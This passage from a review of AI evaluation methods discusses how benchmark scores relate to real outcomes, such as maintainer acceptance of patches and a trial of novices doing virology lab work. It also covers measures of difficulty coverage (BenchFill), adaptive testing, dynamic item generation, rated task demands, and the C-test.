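| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are rough because the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of lengths. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in maintainer acceptance, partly because its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. A mapping in which acceptance always rises with test score could not reproduce that reversal.

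METR found no sign that the gap narrows for stronger systems. Measured in percentage points, the gap grew by an estimated 9.6 a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only systems that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 (standard error 12.1). The gap appeared to shrink in one of the three projects.

The gap would widen as test scores rose even if the quality of passing patches stayed the same. If maintainers always accepted 57% of passing patches (after the adjustment), the gap would be 43% of the test score, or 14 points for a system that scores 32% and 28 points for one that scores 66%. Given the five systems' release dates, the gap would then widen by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. The trend therefore doesn't show that stronger systems' passing patches are any less acceptable.

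The adjusted gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, the difference may reflect one person's standards. Either way, an analyst can't safely apply the average discount to a new project. METR also stresses that the AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might remove many of the problems.

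Later benchmarks have started to use the maintainers' standard directly. *FrontierCode* (2026), a post by the software company Hyrax, describes a benchmark from Cognition. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped to set its criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's hardest subset, 13.4%. The problems differ from METR's, so the low score does not mean that acceptance rates have fallen.

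### Novices in a laboratory

Scores on tests of biological knowledge suggested that AI could substantially help people in the laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such systems would help beginners do laboratory work.

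In a randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks related to virology. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to leading AI systems and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome.

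Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. Their respondents included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table compares the median forecasts with the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
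| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the overall forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the success rates that most forecasters expected. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because so few people succeeded in either group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling of the success rate remains possible. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

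The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest modest help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step.

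Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the difference between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also not have used the systems as effectively as they could have. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

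The trial alone cannot calibrate a curve. Members of the AI group could switch freely between systems from three companies, so their results reflect a mix of systems with different scores. Researchers who repeat the trial with newer systems can use the internet group's 6.6% as a baseline for planning. After learning the results, the forecasters expected an AI group to reach 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

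### Evidence from other benchmarks and from use

Large datasets exist for predicting one benchmark from others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Each configuration was a language model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, so a configuration that did well on academic tests usually did well on the economic ones too.

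Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A three-factor summary predicted them somewhat better than a single general index, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 on scores with a variance of 1. The three-factor summary did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

These results support using existing scores to fill in a missing one, which is what Epoch's common scale does. They don't show that any of the scores predict performance on real work, because the economic benchmarks are also tests. The systems' release dates also accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so some of the agreement reflects general progress.

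*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of supposedly similar abilities agree. It warns that comparing a new benchmark with an older one proves little if nobody has validated the older one. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relation between common-sense test scores and practical usefulness as still relatively unmapped.

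Studies of deployed systems mostly report unfavourable results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong scores were often not reliably useful. These are documented cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which high-scoring systems still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A high score might still predict how rare unsafe answers are, even though it doesn't guarantee safe ones. Testing that would require error rates for systems at several score levels. The report also mentions error-prone systems that had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable systems. This is stronger evidence against a mapping, because a mapping based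 on those scores would predict similar outcomes for both.

### Why outcome data stay sparse

The strongest AI systems tend to have the least outcome data, because new systems come out faster than trials can be completed. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading systems came out while it was running. Participants had access to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five of 39 sessions, and the results were published six months after the trial ended.

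In its post on the trial, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. It argues that adding another AI system is straightforward because most costs are fixed. The laboratory and procedures are fixed costs, but each added system needs its own group of participants. A trial needs about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 7% to 14%. Comparing four systems with a control group would therefore take about 1,500 people, nearly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

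Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, despite their strong coding scores. METR began a follow-up that August but now considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR also notes that many developers run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a simple measure of productivity.

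### How few points leave the top of the curve open

METR's maintainer study provides outcomes for five systems, too few to determine the shape of the trend. The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* from Entropic Thoughts leaves out each system in turn and predicts its acceptance rate from the other four. A constant rate predicts best, with a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 11 for a rising line. A one-point difference across five systems cannot establish the post's conclusion that AI systems had not become better programmers for over a year, and one-shot acceptance of patches is only one part of programming.

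The problem gets much worse beyond the tested systems, as an invented example shows. Suppose that maintainers review 100 patches from each of three systems, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and accept 10%, 18% and 30% of them. The table shows three curves fitted to these results. Two are S-curves, one levelling off at 100% and the other at 40%. The 40% limit could arise if many jobs depended on information the AI system never receives.

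| Ability | Observed | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| 4 | not tested | 49% | 62% | 38% |
| 6 | not tested | 69% | 87% | 40% |

All three curves come within 1.5 percentage points of every observation, and the observations have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the fit does not distinguish between the curves. Fitting them to only the two weaker systems does not distinguish them either, because they predict 26%, 30% and 27% for the strongest system, all within one standard error of the observed 30%. But their estimates for a system of ability 6 range from 40% to 87%.

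Collecting more data on the same three systems would be an inefficient way to choose between the curves. The two S-curves differ by only about 1.4 points at ability 1, so telling them apart there would take roughly 3,000 patches. At ability 4 they differ by 24 points, and 100 patches would usually be enough. If maintainers accepted 62% of those, we could rule out a ceiling of 40% but not one of 80%.

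## Measuring which difficulties a benchmark leaves out

Every mapping takes a test result as its input, so it can't reflect an improvement that the test didn't detect. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a benchmark's items cover the difficulty scale. The paper applies both to 25 popular benchmarks and introduces BenchFill, a procedure for writing new items at difficulties where a benchmark has none.

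### How an average score weights difficulty

Sun and colleagues give every item a difficulty z between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), and write s(z) for a model's chance of solving an item of difficulty z. With n items, the benchmark score is

score = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(z_n)] / n

Every item has the same weight, so each range of difficulty counts in proportion to the number of items it contains. If 400 of 500 items are easy, easy items carry 80% of the weight in the score, even if nobody chose that weighting. Mathematicians call such a set of equally weighted points an "empirical measure".

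A benchmark's mix of items is also poor evidence about the mix of tasks in the world. Designers pick items that span a range of difficulty and have clear, checkable answers. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, they don't sample at random from all possible tasks.

Weighting a benchmark's items differently can change the results. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reweighted the items of four benchmarks to allow for correlations between items. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

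### Distance from a target, and the largest gap

The first measure is the Wasserstein distance between the items' difficulties and a target distribution, which is the mix of difficulties that the evaluator cares about. This is the smallest average distance that the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. If the target is an even spread, the analyst sorts the n items by difficulty, pairs the i-th item with the position (i − ½)/n, and averages the distances.

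The table does this for five invented items and also includes two invented models, A and B. B's lead over A at difficulty z is 40z − 15 percentage points, so B is worse on easy items and better on hard ones.

| Item's difficulty | Evenly spaced position | Distance | B's lead at the item | B's lead at the even position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −9 | −3 |
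| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −7 | +5 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −5 | +13 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | +21 | +21 |
| **Average** | | **0.18** | **−2.2** | **+5.0** |

The distance between the benchmark's spread of item difficulties and an even spread is 0.18. B scores 2.2 points below A on this benchmark, but would score 5 points above A on evenly spaced items.

The second measure is the largest gap, the longest stretch of the scale without an item. The stretches below the easiest item and above the hardest also count as gaps. Here the gaps are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.65 and 0.10, so the largest is 0.65.

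### When a ranking cannot flip

Sun and colleagues prove that the distance between the benchmark and target distributions limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison of two models. Let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty scale. The lead on the benchmark then differs from the lead on the target distribution by at most L times the distance. If the lead on the target is larger than this bound, both distributions rank the models in the same order.

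In the example, L is 40 points per unit of difficulty, so the limit is 40 × 0.18 = 7.2 points. B's 5-point lead on the even spread is smaller, so the theorem does not rule out a flip, and one occurs. With 30 items and 32 attempts at each, their formula adds a further margin of about 9 points at 95% confidence for random variation between attempts.

The theorem is hard to apply exactly because an evaluator has to estimate L from the models' results, and there are no results inside a gap. It also matters only for models whose success curves cross. In the one-parameter IRT model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulties, the more able of two models has a better chance of success on every item, so the choice of items can change the size of its expected lead but can't reverse their order. Real models deviate from this pattern, so reversals are possible, but only where difficulty and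 overall ability don't fully explain the results.

### Why an even spread is the default

A second theorem applies when evaluators don't know which difficulties matter. Suppose one model has a given average lead over the whole difficulty scale, but the lead could be concentrated anywhere. Any uneven target might give little weight to the difficulties where most of the lead lies, and the comparison would then understate the lead. An even target has the best worst case because it is the only one that always preserves the full average lead.

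The theorem's definition of the average lead assumes that equal lengths of the difficulty scale are equally important. As with the "no good y-axis" argument, test results can't establish this. Suppose five items have IRT difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the usual logit scale. When these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest gap is 0.25 and the distance from an even spread is 0.06. If we first replace every difficulty b with e^b, which fits the same results equally well, the largest gap becomes 0.64 and the distance 0.24. An even spread is therefore a default only for a particular scale.

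### How an improvement can stay invisible

The third theorem is about detecting progress during training. Suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount throughout a range of difficulty, and an evaluator tests it repeatedly before and after. If the range is no wider than the largest gap, it may contain no items. In that case, the model's chance of success on every item is unchanged, so no statistical test can do better than guessing, however many times the evaluator reruns the benchmark. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it contains at least one item, and enough reruns will reveal the improvement.

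To guarantee a 95% chance of detecting a 20-point improvement on just one of 30 items, the test used in the proof needs about 900 runs per item before training and another 900 after. A better test might need fewer.

A model that solves everything up to difficulty 0.30 could improve to solve everything up to 0.85 without changing its score on the five items above. Models rarely have such a sharp limit, though. Under the logistic curve, a model that improves at medium difficulties also improves somewhat on easier and harder items. If the scale from 0 to 1 spans 10 logits, a rise in ability from 0.40 to 0.75 adds 12 points to the score on these five items and 34 points on evenly spaced ones. The gap would then hide most of the improvement, but not all of it.

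### What 25 benchmarks look like

To estimate difficulties, Sun and colleagues ran 12 openly available language models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on 21 of the benchmarks. They chose one model at random from each of ten score bands on a public leaderboard and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item between 4 and 32 times. For the other four benchmarks, which test AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models, with one attempt per item.

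They then fitted the one-parameter model, with a guessing term for multiple-choice tests, and rescaled the difficulties of each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. Leaving out any one of the 12 models hardly changed the estimates, with correlations of about 0.91 or more. The table shows the highest and lowest values among the 25, along with some informative cases in between:

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
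|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AMC23 (mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME24 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME26 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
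| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval is in both groups. Large question sets tend to be uneven, and small ones tend to have wide gaps. CORE-Bench Hard is the closest to an even spread but has a gap of 0.113 because it has only 45 items.

Much of the result for small benchmarks follows from their size. If 30 items had difficulties spread at random over the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.14. AIME26's largest gap is slightly smaller than that, and AIME24's is slightly larger. Sun and colleagues correctly reply that a gap hides progress whatever caused it, but the remedy for a 30-item contest is then simply more items. HumanEval is more surprising, because its largest gap is nearly five times the 0.035 expected from 164 random difficulties.

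The number of attempts also limits how small the largest gap can be. Each ZebraLogic puzzle has 48 results, four from each of 12 models. In the one-parameter model without guessing, only the number of successes affects an item's estimated difficulty, so the 1,000 puzzles can have at most 49 different estimates. The largest gap between these estimates can't be smaller than 1/48, or 0.021, and the reported gap is 0.027. Most of the reported gap could therefore come from the small number of attempts rather than a lack of suitable puzzles.

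The distance is the more reliable of the two measures. Its standard error is typically about 0.011, so the most uneven benchmarks are clearly uneven. The standard error of the largest gap is between 0.017 and 0.041, which is about as large as the gap itself in several of the larger benchmarks.

### How BenchFill writes the missing items

Writing a new item of a chosen difficulty is hard, even for experts. BenchFill uses a language model to rewrite existing items and then measures how difficult the results are:

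1. It finds the largest gap and sets the target difficulty at the midpoint.
2. It picks the four items closest to the target. The language model rewrites each into four new versions, with up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties as a guide.
3. A second language model checks the answers, and BenchFill discards versions whose answers are wrong.
4. The original 12 models attempt each remaining version. BenchFill estimates its difficulty from their results while keeping the models' abilities fixed, so the new item is on the same scale as the old ones.
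5. The new versions join the pool, and the next round starts from whichever items are now closest to the target.

The search stops when a version's difficulty is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three people then check the chosen item. One original problem was to find how many white rooks fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black ones if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. Changing it to a 9 × 9 board with seven black rooks raised the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

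Sun and colleagues added three items to each of eight benchmarks. This reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, with a range of 21% to 39%. Placing each item exactly at a midpoint would have reduced it by 35%. Rewriting randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts, reduced it by 18%. All 24 added items passed the human check without changes.

They also tested whether filling a gap helps detect progress. For each of three AIME contests, they lightly trained a model to improve around one gap and ran the benchmark 32 times before and after. The model showed no statistically significant gain on the original 30 items in any contest. Adding one BenchFill item made the gain significant in all three, while adding one item from random rewriting did so in none.

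However, the published averages imply that success on the added item rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points in the three cases. In the third, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from never solving the new item to solving it every time, while its average on the other 30 rose by only 0.2 points. That looks more like learning one kind of problem than improving across a range of difficulty. Distinguishing between the two would require several different items in the same gap. Sun and colleagues have released larger versions of four mathematics contests, with 20 to 40 added items each, that would allow such a test.

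### What rescaling to 0–1 hides

The zero point and unit of an IRT scale are conventions. Sun and colleagues set them separately for each benchmark, with the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1, so the stretches below the easiest item and above the hardest always have length zero. The five items in the first example would have difficulties of 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.19 and 1, with a distance of 0.27 and a largest gap of 0.81.

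As a result, neither measure can detect a lack of items harder than the hardest existing one. BenchFill has the same limitation, because it always targets a difficulty between those of two existing items. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored close to full marks on the 2025 AIME, so filling that contest's gaps would help evaluators track weaker models but would do little to separate the strongest.

A single extreme item can also change both measures. Suppose that 11 items are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 logits. When their difficulties are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest gap is 0.10 and the distance from even is 0.02. Adding one item at 5 logits extends the benchmark's range but raises the largest gap to 0.67 and the distance to 0.27. Real benchmarks can also have long tails. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimates difficulties from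 −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of 0.41, for part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Rescaling would put the median at 0.32. If the hardest question were at 3.5 instead, the same median would be rescaled to 0.44.

Rescaling can also hide the opposite problem, where a benchmark's items are nearly all equally hard. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the difficulties of items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, have a standard deviation of only 0.19. Stretching these difficulties to fill the range from 0 to 1 could make them look well spread.

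The cost of a narrow range shows up in the standard error of the ability estimates. Pedler (1993), in *Measurement precision test construction and best test design*, derives a formula for tests with evenly spaced items. The table applies it to two tests of 45 items each, one spanning 4 logits and the other 8:

| Test-taker's distance from the centre | Standard error, 4-logit test | Standard error, 8-logit test |
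|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 1 logit | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 3 logits | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 logits | 1.37 | 0.80 |

The wider test is slightly worse for test-takers in the middle and much better for very strong or very weak ones. After rescaling, both tests have the same distance from even (about 0.006) and the same largest gap (0.023).

Health researchers keep the original scale and plot patients and items on it together, which shows gaps that rescaling would conceal. In *A psychometric assessment of the St. George's respiratory questionnaire*, Lo, Liang and colleagues (2015) studied 240 men with chronic lung disease. They flagged any gap of at least 1 logit and counted the patients who fell outside the range of the items. In one of the questionnaire's three parts, 26% of patients were above the highest item.

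AI evaluators can make the same plot. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, places its strongest model at about 1.63 and many items above that level. The plot shows how far a benchmark's difficulty extends above the strongest model, except where no model has solved the items. In the 25-benchmark study, the statistical model would assign all such items in a benchmark practically the same difficulty, based on its starting assumptions.

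### Whether an even spread suits the purpose

Sun and colleagues present the even spread as a default for evaluators who have no other information, and they offer some evidence that it helps in practice. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they removed items from crowded difficulty ranges and compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing items at random left it at about 0.90. More than half of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and three benchmarks did not improve.

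Agreement with other mathematics tests is a different goal from predicting performance at work. Suppose that 90% of a company's tasks have a difficulty of about 0.2 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.9. In the first example, model A would solve 4.2 percentage points more of these tasks than model B, although B leads by 5 points when difficulties are evenly spread. The uneven benchmark would rank the two models correctly for this company. B would be the better choice for a laboratory that cares only about the hardest tasks.

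If evaluators publish success rates by difficulty, each user can apply their own weights, so a benchmark doesn't need a separate version for every user. But weighting can't replace missing items. To recover the even comparison from the five items, we could weight each item by how much of the difficulty scale lies closest to it. This gives B the correct lead of 5 points, but the single item at 0.90 then accounts for 43% of the score. If that item is faulty, or if B happens to know the trick, the result is wrong. An even spread of items is therefore more useful for collecting data that serves many purposes than for calculating the final score.

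Setting the weights requires knowing how difficult real jobs are for AI systems, which benchmark data don't show. Step 4 of BenchFill could help estimate this, because it can place any task with a clear pass or fail on the existing scale. A company could run the same 12 models on a sample of its own past jobs, estimate their difficulties, and use that distribution as the target. If all 12 models failed most of the jobs, the company would learn only that most of its work is too difficult to place on the scale with those models.

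## Building benchmarks that span easy to very hard tasks

A benchmark author who wants to cover a wide range of difficulty has to find out how difficult each item is. Four recent systems get this information from different places, which determines how far up the scale each can reach:

| Approach | Source of an item's difficulty | Limit at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive testing | Results from thousands of AI models | The hardest item that some of those models have solved |
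| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | Repeated attempts by nine AI models | Items that at least one of the nine sometimes solves |
| Rated demands | A written rubric | The highest level the rubric describes |
| Constructed difficulty | The shortest known hint that makes the item solvable | Items that a small AI model can complete with a hint |

### Adaptive testing

A computerised adaptive test chooses each question according to the test-taker's answers so far. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built such a test, called ATLAS, from the items of five existing benchmarks. They first used results from more than 3,000 language models to estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing probability. A new model then takes the test as follows:

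1. ATLAS sets the ability estimate to 0 and gives the model the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
2. After each answer, ATLAS sets the estimate to the average of all possible abilities, weighted by how probable each one is given the answers so far.
3. It calculates how much information every unused item would provide at the new estimate and picks one of the best five at random, so that the test doesn't rely on a few items.
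4. It stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, but never before 30 items or after 500.

Suppose that the current estimate is 1 and that three four-option items remain (all numbers are invented):

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 45% | 0.35 |

The item exactly at the model's level provides the least information because its curve is shallow. Of the two steep items, the easier one is more informative because a correct answer to the harder one is more likely to be a lucky guess.

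If we ignore the random choice, ATLAS picks the item of difficulty 0.5. Suppose the model's ability has a 25% chance of being 0, a 50% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 2. Models of those abilities would solve the item 45%, 80% and 96% of the time. If the model succeeds, multiplying each ability's probability by its success rate and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 15%, 53% and 32%, and the ability estimate rises from 1 to 1.17. If it fails, the probabilities become 56%, 41% and 4%, and the estimate falls to 0.48. A failure moves the estimate further because success was more likely.

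The table compares ATLAS, with a threshold of 0.1, to a random sample of 100 items. The error is the average distance from the ability estimated with the whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Error, 100 random items | Average items used by ATLAS | Error, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.167 | 70 | 0.155 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 0.103 | 48 | 0.064 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 0.240 | 41 | 0.157 |

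Li and colleagues say that ATLAS reduces the number of items by up to 90%, but on HellaSwag, which has 5,600 items, the reduction is more than 99%. On WinoGrande, ATLAS used 30% fewer items than the random sample and was only slightly more accurate.

A standard error of 0.1 should produce an average error of about 0.08. ATLAS matched this average on TruthfulQA, but its errors on the other two benchmarks were about twice as large, so the stopping rule ended those tests too early. One possible reason is that selecting items by their estimated information favours those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Accuracy also declines for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024, the error was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of models.

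Adaptive testing saves effort within the range that existing items cover but does not extend that range. ATLAS discards items that more than 95% of models solve and items on which results hardly vary, including any that no model solves. A much stronger system would therefore reach the ceiling, whichever items the software chose.

### Writing items where a model succeeds half the time

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, write new items for models whose ability is outside the range that the existing items measure. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, builds each item from a basic request and a few modifications that make it harder. To take an invented example, the request could be for a product description, with a limit of 50 words and a ban on the letter "e" as the modifications.

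Nine openly available language models each attempted every candidate item for the original scale 40 times. An item was kept if at least one model solved it in 20% to 80% of its attempts, and the difficulties of the kept items were then estimated with the one-parameter IRT model.

A new model first takes an adaptive test made of these items. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the nine original models, the software searches for items that it solves about half the time. Each attempted item earns a reward of

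1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the new model's success rate. The reward is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.4 at 20% or 80%, and 0 at either extreme. The search returns more often to requests and modifications that have earned high rewards. It adds modifications when items are too easy and removes them when items are too hard.

As in BenchFill, Wang and colleagues place the new items on the old scale by giving each one 40 times to the nine original models and keeping those models' abilities fixed. They then estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

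For instance, the nine models' abilities at following constrained instructions ranged from −1.25 to 0.96. The model Falcon-H1R-7B's ability was estimated at 1.38 on the old items and 1.76 after 49 new ones were added. The estimate was 1.99 when it was based on the new items and only the old items that the adaptive test had used. The last two estimates differ by 0.23, although their standard errors are below 0.04. Some items probably do not fit the one-parameter model, and the standard errors do not account for this.

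BenchFill fills gaps between existing items, whereas this method can add items above the hardest one. But it can't extend the scale indefinitely. The strongest of the nine models should solve an item of difficulty 1.76 in about 31% of attempts, which is enough to place the item on the scale. If an item were eight units above that model's ability, that model would solve it in 0.03% of attempts, and usually none of the nine would solve it even once in 40 attempts.

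### Rating what a task demands

Benchmark authors can also rate an item's difficulty before any AI system attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what an item demands from a test-taker. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes.

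Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", for level 5 and above. A rubric describes each level and gives three example items for it. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four statements might be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other people's beliefs. A separate percentage records how hard it is to guess the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

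Zhou and colleagues then use the ratings to measure a model's abilities. For each scale, they select items for which no other demand has a higher level, fit a logistic curve to the model's results, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many more level-5 items would reduce its average score on these questions from 62% to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

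To predict success on individual items, they trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, with the item's ratings as input. They measured accuracy as the chance that an item the language model solved got a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed, so random predictions would score 0.5. The predictions averaged 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for entirely new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions scored 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.79 on new ones, so the ratings' advantage on new tasks was small. But using the ratings takes much less compute and shows which demand makes an item hard.

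The ratings can reveal a benchmark's limitations before anyone runs it. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only items with low demands. A test that supposedly measured logical reasoning also required several other abilities. Benchmark designers can also see when they have made an item harder without demanding more skill. For example, ten simple additions scored as one item are harder than a single addition because there are more chances to slip, but they don't require better arithmetic.

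The scales become less reliable at the top. The best models still solved many level-5 items, so their abilities can exceed 5, where there is almost no data. To make the curves fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight. The abilities of the strongest models therefore depend partly on the choice of level 20.

### Deriving difficulty from the task itself

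In Hernández-Orallo's C-test, the test-taker sees the first terms of a sequence and must supply the next five. Hernández-Orallo generates each sequence from a rule, so he knows the answer even if no AI system can find it.

The test measures difficulty in bits with the help of a small language model, called the reference model. For each puzzle, software searches for a hint that enables the reference model to continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty is

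cost of the hint + log₂(number of tokens the reference model processes)

minimised over all hints the software finds. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.) The cost of a hint is the sum of −log₂ P over its tokens, where P is the probability that the reference model gives each token after seeing the sequence and the hint so far. An obvious hint is cheap and a surprising one is expensive.

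Suppose a hint has three tokens with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/32. They contribute 3, 2 and 5 bits, for a total of 10. If the reference model then solves the puzzle in 1,024 tokens, which adds 10 bits, the puzzle's difficulty is 20 bits. This corresponds to a search of about 2²⁰ steps (roughly a million), and each extra bit doubles the search. A puzzle that the reference model solves without a hint in 256 tokens has a difficulty of 8 bits.

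A sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be "c" if each letter appears once more than the one before, or "d" if every letter after "a" appears twice. The software shows more terms until no other rule of similar complexity fits. Of 151 generated puzzles, 107 had a rule that gave consistent results, 71 of those had no serious alternative, and the main reference model could complete 51 with a hint.

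The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 across twelve AI models, and −0.65 for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, while the hardest puzzle is at 380 bits. A small model can therefore help to place items on the difficulty scale even when they are well beyond the strongest model's ability, though few puzzles are in that range.

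The unit depends on the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to one third at 178 bits with a second reference model and at 283 bits with a third. The 283-bit figure is an extrapolation, because the hardest puzzle for that reference model is only 190 bits. Software may also miss a shorter hint, so each difficulty is an upper limit. The method currently covers only sequence puzzles, and most professional tasks don't have a rule from which to calculate their difficulty this way.

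### Items that no system solves

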